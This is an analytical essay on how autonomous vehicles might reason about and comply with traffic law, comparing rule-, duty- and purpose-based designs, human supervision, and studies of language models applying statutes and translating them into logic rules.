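**The hidden bend.** The bend does not change the ban on crossing the line, but it adds a second reason to wait under the duty of care, because D'Amato and colleagues warn that moving into a lane the car cannot see may count as negligence. Only the purpose-based answer changes. Gerdes and Thornton would keep a high weight against crossing where visibility is poor, however much the passengers want to move on, and would consider using the shoulder if it is safe.

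However, the car has to represent what it cannot see. Bench-Capon and Modgil's description of the scene allows three possibilities: no oncoming vehicle, one that can stop safely and one that cannot, with no entry for "unknown". If the car records an unseen vehicle as no vehicle, it will pull out.

Another Dutch rule, Article 19, requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the car takes six seconds and 40 metres to pass the lorry. An oncoming car at 80 km/h covers about 133 metres in six seconds, so the self-driving car needs roughly 173 metres of clear road. If it can see only 100 metres, it still complies with Article 19, because at low speed it can stop well within that distance. But it might force a driver coming round the bend to brake hard.

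**The officer.** Rule-applying reasoning handles this change best. Under Dutch law the officer's signal outranks the ban, so the car must go, though it still owes care to a cyclist whom the officer has overlooked. A car that reasons only from purposes treats the officer's wave merely as evidence that the road is clear. If the officer instead signals it to *wait* on a road that looks empty, it might trust its own sensors and go, even though officers direct traffic so that drivers don't each have to make that judgement.

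**The injured passenger.** A passenger now needs a hospital, but the ban on crossing the line has no exception for that. The two purposes of traffic law, safe and efficient traffic, don't cover the injury either. They still let the car pass when the road is clear, but the car would need a further value, such as life or health, to take the injury into account.

The law does have an answer, in the defence of necessity. Florida's standard jury instructions allow the defence if:

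- the defendant reasonably believed there was an emergency and had not intentionally caused it;
- it threatened somebody with significant harm;
- the harm was real and imminent;
- there was no reasonable way to avoid it except by breaking the law;
- the defendant broke the law in order to avoid it;
- the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused.

To apply this test, the car would have to estimate how badly the passenger is hurt, how long the lorry will stay and whether an ambulance or another route would be quicker.

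D'Amato and colleagues discuss *People v. Morris*, a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, in which the judge remarked that nobody can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Yet their own principle lets the car break a rule only to avoid a collision, so the car could not break one to get an injured passenger to hospital sooner. The principle is easier to program than the defence of necessity because it leaves out some of the cases the defence covers.

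### What each mode requires

| Requirement | Rules | Duties | Purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and classification | Every condition and listed exception | The same, plus who is at risk | Everything that affects the outcome, including what is hidden |
| Norms | A complete rule base with priorities | Duties, their order, and what to do after a breach | The purposes, with a legal source for each |
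| Causal forecast | Little, except for terms such as "causing danger" | Whether a collision is imminent and avoidable | The results of every option, including how others react |
| Ranking of values | None | None, if the order of duties is fixed | Needed whenever the purposes conflict |
| Account of its reasons | Which rule it applied | Which duty prevailed, and on what grounds | Which results it expected and which value it preferred |
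| Time to compute | Short | Short, apart from the forecast | Grows quickly with the number of vehicles |
| What people can check beforehand | The rules and their priorities | The order of duties | The values and the forecasting model, but not every result |

Computing time grows fastest for purpose-based reasoning. With five actions each, two vehicles have 25 combinations, three have 125, and two vehicles planning two moves ahead have 625. A car has time for this computation while waiting behind a lorry, but very little when approaching one at 50 km/h.

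People can check rules without access to the rest of the car. Collenette and colleagues analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and kept the program's rules close to the text, so that a regulator can compare the two. The regulator must separately test whether the car follows the advice.

An agent's account of its reasons matters most after something has gone wrong. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, notes that a rule-following agent can always say that it obeyed the rules. That would not excuse a driver who hit a pedestrian rather than swerve across the centre of the road. If the designers simply removed the forbidden actions from its options, the agent may have no record of the rules it is following. An agent that argues from values can explain which value it preferred, so people can judge whether it made a poor forecast or had the wrong priorities.

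Perception matters in every mode. To drive anywhere in the Netherlands, according to Prakken, a vehicle must be able to do much more than avoid obstacles:

- classify unusual traffic, since Article 16 forbids cutting across military columns and motorised funeral processions;
- read signs that are missing from its map, such as temporary stop signs at roadworks;
- distinguish police officers from other pedestrians and follow their directions;
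- adapt its speed to the road surface, the weather, bus stops and anything that blocks its view;
- interpret gestures and eye contact;
- predict what other people will do, including the mistakes of cyclists and pedestrians.

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so they must be able to detect lanes, traffic lights and other road users, at least where they operate. Their record is weaker evidence for the less often needed abilities on Prakken's list. A taxi may go for months without meeting a funeral procession, and one that stops for anybody standing in the road will get through many encounters with police officers without understanding their gestures.

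German law does not rely on vehicles having every ability on the list. The main regulation, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022, last amended in May 2026), covers autonomous driving only in defined operating areas. The vehicle must recognise the limits of its system and be able to ask a human supervisor to approve an alternative manoeuvre.

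### Deciding which mode to use

On a clear road, the car would wait if it reasoned from rules or duties, but pass if it reasoned from purposes. The agent therefore needs a way to choose between these modes, a need recognised in the University of Hamburg project. A designer could fix the order of the modes, specify what triggers a change from one to another, or let the agent choose.

**A fixed order.** D'Amato and colleagues put the duty of care first, avoiding harm second and the traffic code third. The car considers mobility only where a rule leaves room for judgement, for instance by using the word "practicable". This order is predictable and easy to check, but it keeps the car and its injured passenger behind the lorry until the lorry moves. If developers think a rule restricts mobility without improving safety, D'Amato and colleagues want them to raise it with regulators. That seems the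 right way to deal with a badly placed line, but it won't help this passenger.

The engineers have not always agreed on the order. In 2016, Gerdes and Thornton observed that people treat many traffic laws as costs, and suggested that cars might do the same. The 2022 paper, which Gerdes also co-wrote, requires strict compliance except to avoid a collision. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* supports the stricter view but reports that some people in the industry prefer "naturalistic driving", in which a car speeds if the humans around it do.

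The agent needs a trigger for weighing its constraints against each other. Gerdes and Thornton's controller obeys its constraints until it cannot satisfy all of them, and only then compares the costs of violating each one. This works when a car must either cross a line or hit somebody. In the lorry case, the comparison never starts, because a stationary car satisfies both the ban on crossing and the ban on collisions.

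The designer could use a delay as the trigger instead. Gerdes and Thornton similarly suggest that the car might use the shoulder only after it has stopped and found no other way to move. But a long wait isn't always exceptional. A lorry at a closed level crossing may stand still for several minutes, and the car should not drive round it.

Uncertainty could also be the trigger, so that the car reconsiders or asks for help when its confidence falls below some level. Engineers would then have to weigh the values in advance, by deciding how sure the car must be before it crosses a line and whether that level should be the same for avoiding a plastic bag as for avoiding a fallen pedestrian. The trigger also fails when the car is confident but wrong, for example because it has missed a cyclist.

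Bench-Capon takes up a suggestion by the philosopher R. M. Hare, who treated moral rules as shortcuts for familiar situations. An agent would usually follow its rules, but would reason from first principles in unfamiliar or critical cases if it had time. To do this, it must first recognise that a case is unfamiliar. Bench-Capon also points out that an agent cannot accurately predict consequences in situations its designer did not foresee. It may therefore be least able to reason well from first principles in the cases that most require it.

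**An open choice.** The agent could instead decide afresh each time whether the case is exceptional. This leads to a regress:

1. The car asks whether the lorry justifies departing from the rule.
2. If it answers by applying a second rule about exceptions, it must ask whether the case is an exception to *that* rule.
3. If it answers from the purposes of traffic law, it has already chosen to reason from purposes, and needs a justification for that choice.
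4. Any method it uses to justify the choice needs a justification too.

Something other than further reasoning has to end the regress, such as a fixed rule, a time limit or a person with authority to decide. In RoTRA, it ends with the context the car sends. If the car sends "standard", it gets no emergency rules. If it sends "emergency", it gets only emergency rules, and most of the Highway Code no longer applies. The program does not check whether the car chose the right context. It does not check its own advice for conflicts either, so the car also has to decide what to do when two rules conflict.

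Under the plans for the German system, the car behind the lorry would propose crossing the line, and a human supervisor would decide whether it may. *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, a summary of the plans by the law firm Rödl & Partner, describes a supervisor who may work from a control centre. The supervisor can approve or specify a manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle, but the vehicle plans and carries out all the driving itself.

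This works well for a car that has already stopped, because it can wait for an answer. It is less practical for a large fleet that keeps meeting stopped lorries. The supervisor must currently be a natural person. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants the law to allow companies as well, and its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that an organisation with clearly assigned roles could supervise larger fleets. The company would still need to decide which of its staff or programs may send a car across a solid line.

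## Language models that reason about law in ordinary words

A company that supervises a large fleet could leave some of these decisions to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a model is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given the published traffic code and a plain description of the lorry, it can answer in ordinary English whether the car may pass. Nobody has to define "obstruction", rank the rules or list the exceptions. If its answers are reliable, much of the work of formalising law may be unnecessary.

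University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, who cited surveys suggesting that most US federal judges use AI tools in some way. One appeal judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy, a question that a logic program would have needed its user to answer.

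### A war-crimes appeal

Several experiments give a model a case that human judges have already decided. One such case, an appeal from an international tribunal, comes from Spamann and Klöhn (2016), *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They wrote four versions, varying whether a weak precedent supported or opposed the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide one version.

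The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the lower court differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were only about 16 judges per defendant. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but not what the defendant was like.

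Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The case came from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, which was the opposite of how the judges had decided. Law students had behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

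They do not think this makes GPT-4o the better judge. In a passage quoted by Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, they argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. GPT-4o decided in nearly the same way as the students, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals are.

That argument takes the professionals as the standard. Spamann and Klöhn had chosen legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant, so on that point GPT-4o and the students came closer to what the law officially requires. The precedent, however, was weak, and a judge may have good reason to give a weak precedent little force.

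### Choosing between the laws of two states

The second experiment concerns the question in *Babcock v. Jackson* of which state's law applies to an accident. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case. The judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, using the method of the state where they were supposed to be sitting, either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming uses the old rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota uses a standard, under which the court looks for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann also varied the places involved and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

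They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard. Sympathy had no measurable effect this time. Their own summary, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Lutzi, 2023), adds that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to follow the old rule instead.

Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). According to passages from the paper quoted on Hacker News, an online forum, GPT-5 made no errors under either the rule or the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, though some other models did not. The judges made errors even under the rule.

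Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, a definition they take from the original experiment. This is clear enough under the Wyoming rule, because the place of the accident determines the answer. But they concede that a judge who departs from a surface reading of the South Dakota standard may be using the discretion it allows. GPT-5's perfect score is therefore better evidence of correct legal reasoning in the Wyoming versions than in the South Dakota ones.

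A one-line Prolog program would also get every Wyoming version right, given the location of the accident. GPT-5 had to find both the rule and the relevant fact in materials written for judges, which people have to do for a logic program. But all the versions came from a single case, and the original experiment had been public for years, so the model may have been trained on it.

### Law or justice, but not both

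Unlike the two experiments above, the six in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) set a rule directly against a fair result. They used short case descriptions and covered about 50,000 decisions in total, comparing GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

The people balanced the rule against the circumstances of the case, while the models mostly applied whichever one the instructions mentioned. They largely left justice out of their reasoning and decisions when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide according to justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, although both affected people. The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir told them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what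 a judge would decide, but remained far more rigid than people.

The models could evidently reason in either way, but they failed to combine the two, which an agent must do to decide when a rule should give way. A car with the same tendency, carrying an injured passenger, would wait behind the lorry if instructed to obey traffic law. If instructed to do what was best, it might cross the line whenever that saved time. In both cases, whoever wrote the instructions would have chosen between rules and purposes before the car met the lorry.

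Some designers may want that, since it gives them a fixed order of reasoning modes. An alternative is to describe the balance in the instructions, for example "follow the law unless the result would be grossly unjust". The model must then decide what is grossly unjust. The softer prompts in these experiments also moved the models only part of the way towards human behaviour.

The models also varied much less than people from one decision to the next. Katz and Zamir consider this consistency generally a virtue but also discuss its drawbacks. One drawback is especially important for a fleet, because a model that misunderstands a rule gets the same kind of case wrong in every car, while a judge's misunderstanding affects only some cases.

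### Tax, baggage and immigration rules

Many legal questions, such as how much tax somebody owes, have a definite answer. DeonticBench is a set of such questions, each with a statute or policy and the facts of a case. It covers US federal tax, airline baggage fees and immigration appeals. The rules are long, and a provision often depends on a definition or exception elsewhere in the text.

Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, used the hard questions from DeonticBench to compare two ways of giving a model the law. In the first, the prompt contains the entire statute and the model answers in one go. In the second, the statute is a file on a computer that the model can operate through typed commands. The model searches for a term, reads the passages it finds, follows cross-references and can run a short program to do the arithmetic. These are some of the scores for calculating tax, with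 the better of the two main sets of tools:

| Model | Statute in the prompt | Model looks up the statute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 11% |

The four models perform about equally when given the whole statute. Looking things up helps the two proprietary models and harms the two open ones. On the baggage questions, the open models' scores all fell almost to zero. Dou and colleagues think the extra steps let weaker models build shaky reasoning into longer, more confident wrong answers. But they also counted a run as wrong if it took more than ten minutes or failed for technical reasons, so some of the fall may be unrelated to law.

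The scores probably understate what models can do now, because Dou and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the two GPT models and newer models have since come out. Even so, a score of 60% means two in five tax calculations were wrong. A statute encoded in Catala gives the same answer every time, and an error stays fixed once someone corrects it.

The models' computing demands also limit where they can be used. Qwen3.5-122B processed about 401,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per question with the simpler tools, roughly four times as many as the proprietary models. A ten-minute wait for an answer is acceptable for an engineer preparing a rule base but too long for a moving car.

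### What counted as correct

The right sentence for a case is unknown, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence in its place. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did, and the paper suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

The comparison favours models whose sentences are close to the judges' average. Suppose three judges impose two, four and six years for the same offence. Their average is four years, and they deviate from it by a mean of 1.33 years. A model that always gives five years deviates by only one, so it scores better than the judges, although none of them chose five years. Small deviations show that a model's sentences are typical, which is useful if the aim is to reduce disparities between courts, but they don't show that the sentences are right.

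*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026) relied on another substitute, the preferences of law professors. Professors are well placed to spot a bad answer, but they may also reward good writing.

| Test | What counted as correct |
|---|---|
| War-crimes appeal (Posner and Saran) | Nothing; the test measured which changes affected the decision |
| Choice of law with GPT-5 | The outcome of a plain reading of the law |
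| Law against justice (Katz and Zamir) | Nothing; human decisions served as a comparison |
| Sentencing | The judges' average |
| Tax questions (Dou and colleagues) | The right amount of tax |
| Immigration appeals (Dou and colleagues) | The outcome of the appeal |

Only the tax questions and the Wyoming rule test whether a model applies the law correctly in the way a logic program does. GPT-5 made no errors on the Wyoming rule, which is simple. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning off, got fewer than a third of the hard tax questions right when given only the statute. The length of the tax statute and the amount of arithmetic probably explain much of the difference.

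### Changing the question slightly

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not ready for judges to use. They reply to several enthusiasts, including the judge in the trampoline case, two scholars who used models to interpret contracts and a lawyer who had Claude write opinions from entire case files.

Their first objection is that the results are unreliable. Small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of a question can alter the answer, often by enough to change who wins the case. They compare a single query to a survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, add that using a model to find a word's ordinary meaning still requires discretion. A judge has to decide, for instance, whether to ask if a trampoline "is landscaping" or if a landscaper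 might install one.

This may be compatible with GPT-5's perfect record and the low variability that Katz and Zamir found, because a model can give the same answer to the same question a hundred times and a different answer when somebody rephrases it. The kind of question matters as well. Under the Wyoming rule, one fact settles the case, and most rewordings don't change that fact. Whether a trampoline is landscaping depends on a term with open texture, so rewording the question can change the answer more easily. Newer models may also be steadier, since irrelevant changes in the order of a procedure still affect GPT-5.2's judgements, but less than they affect GPT-4o's.

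A car's perception software would describe a scene to the language model less carefully than a lawyer would. It might call the same lorry "parked" in one report and "stationary" in the next. Testing should therefore include many descriptions of each scene, to check whether the model's answer changes without a legal reason.

The second objection would remain even if the answers never varied, because consistent answers can still measure the wrong thing. Grimmelman and colleagues say that enthusiasts have not shown that a model's predictions about text measure what a legal text means to the people who use it. A persuasive opinion also does not prove that sound reasoning produced it. People trust judicial opinions partly because writing one used to require working through the sources, and a model can now produce one without that work.

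I find this convincing about models but too generous to judges. In the war-crimes experiment, the judges wrote about a precedent that had no detectable effect on their decisions and left out the defendant, who did influence what they decided. Their stated reasons were no better a guide to their decisions than Posner thinks a model's are. Courts can partly cope with this because another court can review those reasons on their merits. A passenger in an autonomous car can't appeal before the car moves, so the people responsible for the car need some way to check its reasoning other than reading its explanation.

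### Having a model write the rules

One way to get reasoning that people can check is to use the language model earlier, to translate a statute into logical rules. Experts then correct the rules, and an ordinary reasoning program applies them. This could save a lot of work, since Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, estimate that an experienced human coder gets through four or five pages a day.

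They tested OpenAI and DeepSeek models on an Australian code about how telecommunications companies handle complaints. One model splits the text into short passages. For each passage, a model then names the basic facts, works out the if-then structure, identifies what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and writes the rules. In a variant, one model names the facts and another writes the rules. Horner and colleagues report promising agreement with rules written by experts, and their examples show what can go wrong:

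- **A missing rule.** A company may close a complaint if the customer consents or if it has complied with any one of three clauses. Otherwise it may not. A model wrote the four permissions and left out the prohibition.
- **The wrong kind of norm.** An early version said that a company *must* close a complaint when the customer consents.
- **Invented conditions.** Some rules used facts that had nothing to do with the text.
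- **"And" for "or".** A model required several conditions together where any one of them was enough.

The first error is easy to overlook because each of the four permissions is correct, but without the prohibition, no rule stops a company from closing any complaint. Horner and colleagues halve a passage's score when something is missing, so this translation would get 0.5 out of 1 if its rules were otherwise perfect. It would score zero on their stricter measure, which is more useful for anyone who plans to run the rules. The output also varied between runs, even with the randomness setting at zero and a fixed seed.

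People make similar mistakes when they encode rules by hand. Sartor and colleagues, for example, left the turning condition out of a Highway Code rule. A model makes mistakes faster, so checking takes up a larger share of the work.

### Traffic rules and denied conditionals

May Myo Zin and colleagues tried to translate traffic rules into Prolog without human help, in a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language*. Their prompt takes a model through four steps:

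1. Identify who must or may do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions.
2. Fill in the scene that the rule takes for granted.
3. Arrange these elements into a logical structure.
4. Write the Prolog rule.

For "Do not cross a solid white line", the second step adds the assumption that the road has at least two lanes and a line separating them. A human reader makes this assumption without noticing. At this step, a model could also add an assumption the legislature never made.

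With this prompt, the model translated 15 of 20 real traffic rules correctly. It got 12 right when it translated the text directly into Prolog with 19 worked examples, and 11 when people had first rewritten the rules in a loose form of Logical English. The four steps may well help, but a lead of three rules out of 20 is weak evidence. At the same error rate, the model would mistranslate about 77 of the Highway Code's 307 rules.

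Some sentences are hard to translate because ordinary language and logic treat "if" differently. In propositional logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Whoever denies it therefore asserts that P is true and Q is false:

¬(P → Q) is equivalent to P ∧ ¬Q

People usually mean much less when they deny a conditional. Bianca Steffes and Diogo Sasdelli give the example of a defence lawyer who admits that her client was at the scene of the crime. She asks the judge whether being there implies guilt, and when the judge says no, she claims that her client is logically innocent. If P means that the client was there and Q that he is guilty, her claim follows from the formula above, but the judge only meant that his presence does not prove that he is guilty.

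Steffes and Sasdelli gave this dialogue and three others to GPT-5, Meta's Llama 3.3 and LogicLinguist, a tool for translating English into logic. They used a simple prompt and then a longer one that drew attention to denied conditionals.

| System | Correct with the simple prompt | Correct with the longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| LogicLinguist | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

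All three systems got the lawyer's dialogue wrong with both prompts. The outputs from GPT-5 and LogicLinguist included a remark that the judge's answer would not justify a finding of innocence. But they also included the formula that implies that finding, so a program that received only the formula would acquit the client.

Four dialogues are too few to estimate how often this happens, and none comes from a statute. But guidance for drivers contains similar sentences. "A green light does not mean that you may enter the junction" could become "the light is green and you may not enter". A car that added this to its rule base would infer that every light is green and that it may never enter a junction.

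### Leaving the conclusion to a reasoner

In *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy*, Constant, Westermann and colleagues (2024) sketched an early combined design for vehicles. They wanted a manufacturer to be able to ship the same car to France, Australia and the United States and have it comply with the law in each country. They thought writing every country's rules into the software by hand would take too much work.

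The design combines a language model with a legal decision path, a series of questions whose answers lead to a legal outcome. A Bayesian network, which calculates how likely one thing is given others, then supports the car's decision. In the example, the car has to decide whether it may start its engine under Article 38750 of the California Vehicle Code. If it does not meet the legal criteria, it stays off. Constant and colleagues present this as a simple numerical proof of principle. Deciding whether to start is also an easy case, because a parked car has time to compute an answer and can safely stay off.

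Probabilities let such a system represent uncertainty about the facts, which an ordinary rule cannot do. Suppose a car may start only if three independent conditions hold, and each has a 90% probability of holding. The probability that starting is lawful is then at most about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The explicit steps would also help a manufacturer in court. Constant and colleagues imagine that a company's machine has injured somebody and the company must explain each step of legal reasoning behind the machine's decision. The company could show which questions the system considered and what answers it used. It could not explain in the same way why the language model extracted those questions from the statute, so it would need a record that somebody had checked them against the text.

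If engineers translate a country's traffic law into machine-executable rules before the cars arrive, lawyers can check the rules, test them on known cases and freeze them. A car that translates the local code itself at the border may omit a prohibition and start driving before anyone notices. Constant and colleagues want the process tested, validated and accredited, which is much easier when the whole fleet uses one translation.

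Nobody can translate the facts in advance, because they change from one second to the next. The trade-secret experiment by Fungwacharakorn and colleagues shows how one might test this translation separately. They chose eight factors and had two language models each write a case description for every combination except those with no factors or all eight, which made 254 descriptions per model. They then asked the models which factors each description contained. Since they knew which factors each description was supposed to contain, they could count the misses and false alarms for each factor. However, a description might have lacked one of those factors, and a model that read it accurately would then be marked wrong.

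An engineer could do the same with traffic scenes, by generating thousands of descriptions of stopped lorries and counting how often the system labels a lorry as parked when it is giving way. The reasoner cannot catch these mistakes because it takes the model's description as given.

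## Fixed rules or explicit deliberation: how should an agent comply?

A car needs legal descriptions of stopped lorries only if it reasons about the law while it drives, which it may not have to do. Prakken distinguishes three designs for a law-abiding vehicle, which he calls regimentation, reasoning and training. Only a car with the reasoning design considers the law while driving.

### Three designs and how to check them

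Regimentation means building a car so that it cannot behave unlawfully. A speed governor does this for a single rule. Engineers can go further with model checking, in which a program searches a mathematical model of the car for any sequence of events that ends in unlawful behaviour. The program needs a description of lawful behaviour, but the car never uses it. If the search finds nothing, the car is guaranteed to behave lawfully, but only in the situations the model covers.

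A reasoning car stores a representation of the law and applies it to its possible actions. Lawyers can compare the car's rules with the legislation, and engineers can test whether it draws the right conclusions from them, but neither check shows that the car describes its surroundings correctly.

A trained car learns lawful behaviour through practice. In March 2016 Google reported that it gave its cars basic abilities, such as detecting other road users, and then a lot of practice in varied situations. This design doesn't aim to guarantee lawful behaviour, so engineers test the car on a "play book" of scenarios. Prakken cites a warning by Ronald Leenes and Federica Lucivero, who study law and robotics, that a play book contains an unstated model of traffic law, which may be incomplete or too simple. For example, if the play book doesn't include a funeral procession, a car that would drive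 through one could still pass the tests.

### Agents that can choose to break a rule

Most research on agents that reason about norms aims at compliance. A few recent agents can also violate a norm on purpose, and they show what a designer has to decide before allowing this.

Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, let a human controller set the agent to "safe", "normal" or "risky" and change the setting partway through a task. Their example is a mining robot on a grid of nine locations, which has to collect gold, silver and iron in that order. In safe mode it may enter only low-risk locations, and in normal mode also medium-risk ones. In risky mode it ignores both the danger and the required order. The robot needs 14 steps in safe mode, 12 in normal mode and 7 in risky mode. If the controller switches it to normal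 after three steps and to risky after seven, it needs 10.

The robot leaves a person to judge whether an emergency justifies breaking the rules. But risky mode switches off every rule at once, so a controller who only wants the ores in a different order must also let the robot into dangerous places.

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, distinguish between violations by giving each rule a penalty of one to three points. Their car plans routes through a small simulated city. Normally it looks for the plan with the lowest penalty and uses travel time to break ties. In emergency mode, time comes first and penalties break ties. In one example the two modes give these results:

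| Mode | Penalty points | Time units | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 67 | Takes a longer route and waits for a stopped school bus |
| Emergency | 15 | 30 | Passes a no-entry sign and breaks every speed limit on its route |

The emergency plan includes driving at 85 mph where the limit is 25. Exceeding a limit by 20 mph or more carries a fixed three-point penalty, and the model treats all speeds above 55 mph as equally quick, so the plan would have scored the same at 65 mph.

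Tummala and Inclezan saw that a three-point penalty was too small for rules that protect people. They suggest 50 points for failing to stop for pedestrians or a school bus, and a constraint that rejects any plan incurring this penalty. With this constraint, the car stops for people crossing the road even in an emergency, whereas it drove on under an earlier framework that counted only moves.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent estimates two things for each action, the number of violations it will lead to and the reward. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest reward. Suppose a taxi has to collect a customer, and there is a parking space nearby:

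| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 1 | 100 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 1 | 80 |

The taxi continues at 50 km/h. Alcaraz keeps violations separate from the reward because a large enough reward would otherwise outweigh any penalty. A designer who finds this too strict can add a tolerance margin. With a margin of 0.3, the agent would choose an action with 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15 over one with no expected violations and a reward of 10. The designer therefore has to decide how much law-breaking to accept.

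During training, a separate program determines what counts as a violation by comparing arguments from models of the parties concerned. For example, the taxi company's model contains the argument that taxis may stop on the road to let customers in, and the police model contains the counterargument that this exception doesn't apply when there is a parking space nearby. Engineers can remove the program after training, and the taxi then drives without evaluating these arguments.

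### The case for fixed conformance

The argument for building an agent to conform to fixed rules has three premises:

1. Designers can specify lawful conduct before the agent acts.
2. People can verify that the agent meets the specification.
3. Other people need to be able to predict what the agent will do.
4. So the agent should conform to the specification and not decide for itself what the law requires.

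Traffic law gives the first premise considerable support. General criminal law consists of prohibitions, but Dutch traffic rules mostly tell drivers what to do in particular situations. There are few of them, they seldom change, and only one refers to a driver's state of mind. Even the liability rules imply usable instructions. The owner of a car that hits a pedestrian or cyclist is nearly always liable, so a prudent driver slows down near bus stops and expects cyclists to make mistakes. Prakken concludes that researchers should spend less effort on dilemmas such as whether to hit a pedestrian or a wall, and more on driving carefully enough to avoid them.

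The second premise holds better for some specifications than for others. Engineers can verify that a car never exceeds 25 mph whatever its cameras detect, but not that it never causes danger, because danger depends on everything else on the road.

To support the third premise, Prakken cites the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick for the view that reasoning from first principles is undesirable in traffic, where strangers have to coordinate within seconds. Harry Surden and Mary-Anne Williams add that people find self-driving cars hard to predict, and suggest that a car should signal to people nearby that it has detected them and what it is about to do.

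The Google car that drove at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone is a good test of this argument because it met its specification. Anyone who knew about Google's 25 mph cap could have verified that the car obeyed it and predicted the car's speed. But Californian law forbids driving so slowly as to block "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless the lower speed is necessary for safe operation, because of a slope, or to comply with the law. According to Prakken, the police considered the car in breach of this rule. Each driver stuck behind it lost about 47 seconds a mile compared with driving at 35 mph.

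The specification was at fault because it served one purpose of traffic law, safety, and left out the other, the flow of traffic. Keeping below the speed limit was no defence, since the limit forbids going faster but does not permit every lower speed.

Google could have corrected this with another fixed rule, such as pulling over when five vehicles are waiting behind the car. The car could then have dealt with the queue without deliberating, but somebody would still have had to decide what counts as "normal and reasonable". Google might also have argued that its software was not yet safe at higher speeds. A court would then have had to decide whether "necessary for safe operation" covers the limits of the car as well as those of the road.

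A car that deliberated would not necessarily have done better. Harders and Inclezan's earlier planner, which took account of norms, sometimes drove at 5 mph where the limit was 25, because it minimised the number of moves regardless of how long they took. Designers who overlook the traffic behind when they set a speed cap may also overlook it when they choose the values a car should weigh.

### The case for deliberation

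The opposing argument starts from the content of the law:

1. The law contains general exceptions and purposes as well as specific rules.
2. Nobody can list every case in which an exception or a purpose changes the result.
3. An agent that follows only a list will therefore sometimes break the law, or obey a rule that does not apply.
4. Judgement at the time of acting can catch these cases.
5. So the agent should deliberate about the law as it acts.

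The first two premises hold well beyond traffic. In *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law*, Prakken mentions that Dutch civil law sets aside the statutory rules between creditors and debtors where applying them would be unreasonable. He also imagines a university that admits a student who missed a strict deadline for some silly reason. No legal exception covers the student, but Prakken points out that the reasoning is the same whether an exception is legal or social.

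The fourth premise is the weakest, because an agent that can recognise a real exception can also see one where there is none. Suppose one in 10,000 encounters with a solid line justifies crossing it, and a car judges 99% of both exceptional and ordinary cases correctly. In a million encounters, it would cross rightly 99 times and wrongly 9,999 times. An accuracy of 99% can therefore be far too low when real exceptions are rare, but we cannot decide the matter from these numbers alone, because many of the wrongful crossings might harm nobody and one of the justified ones might save a life.

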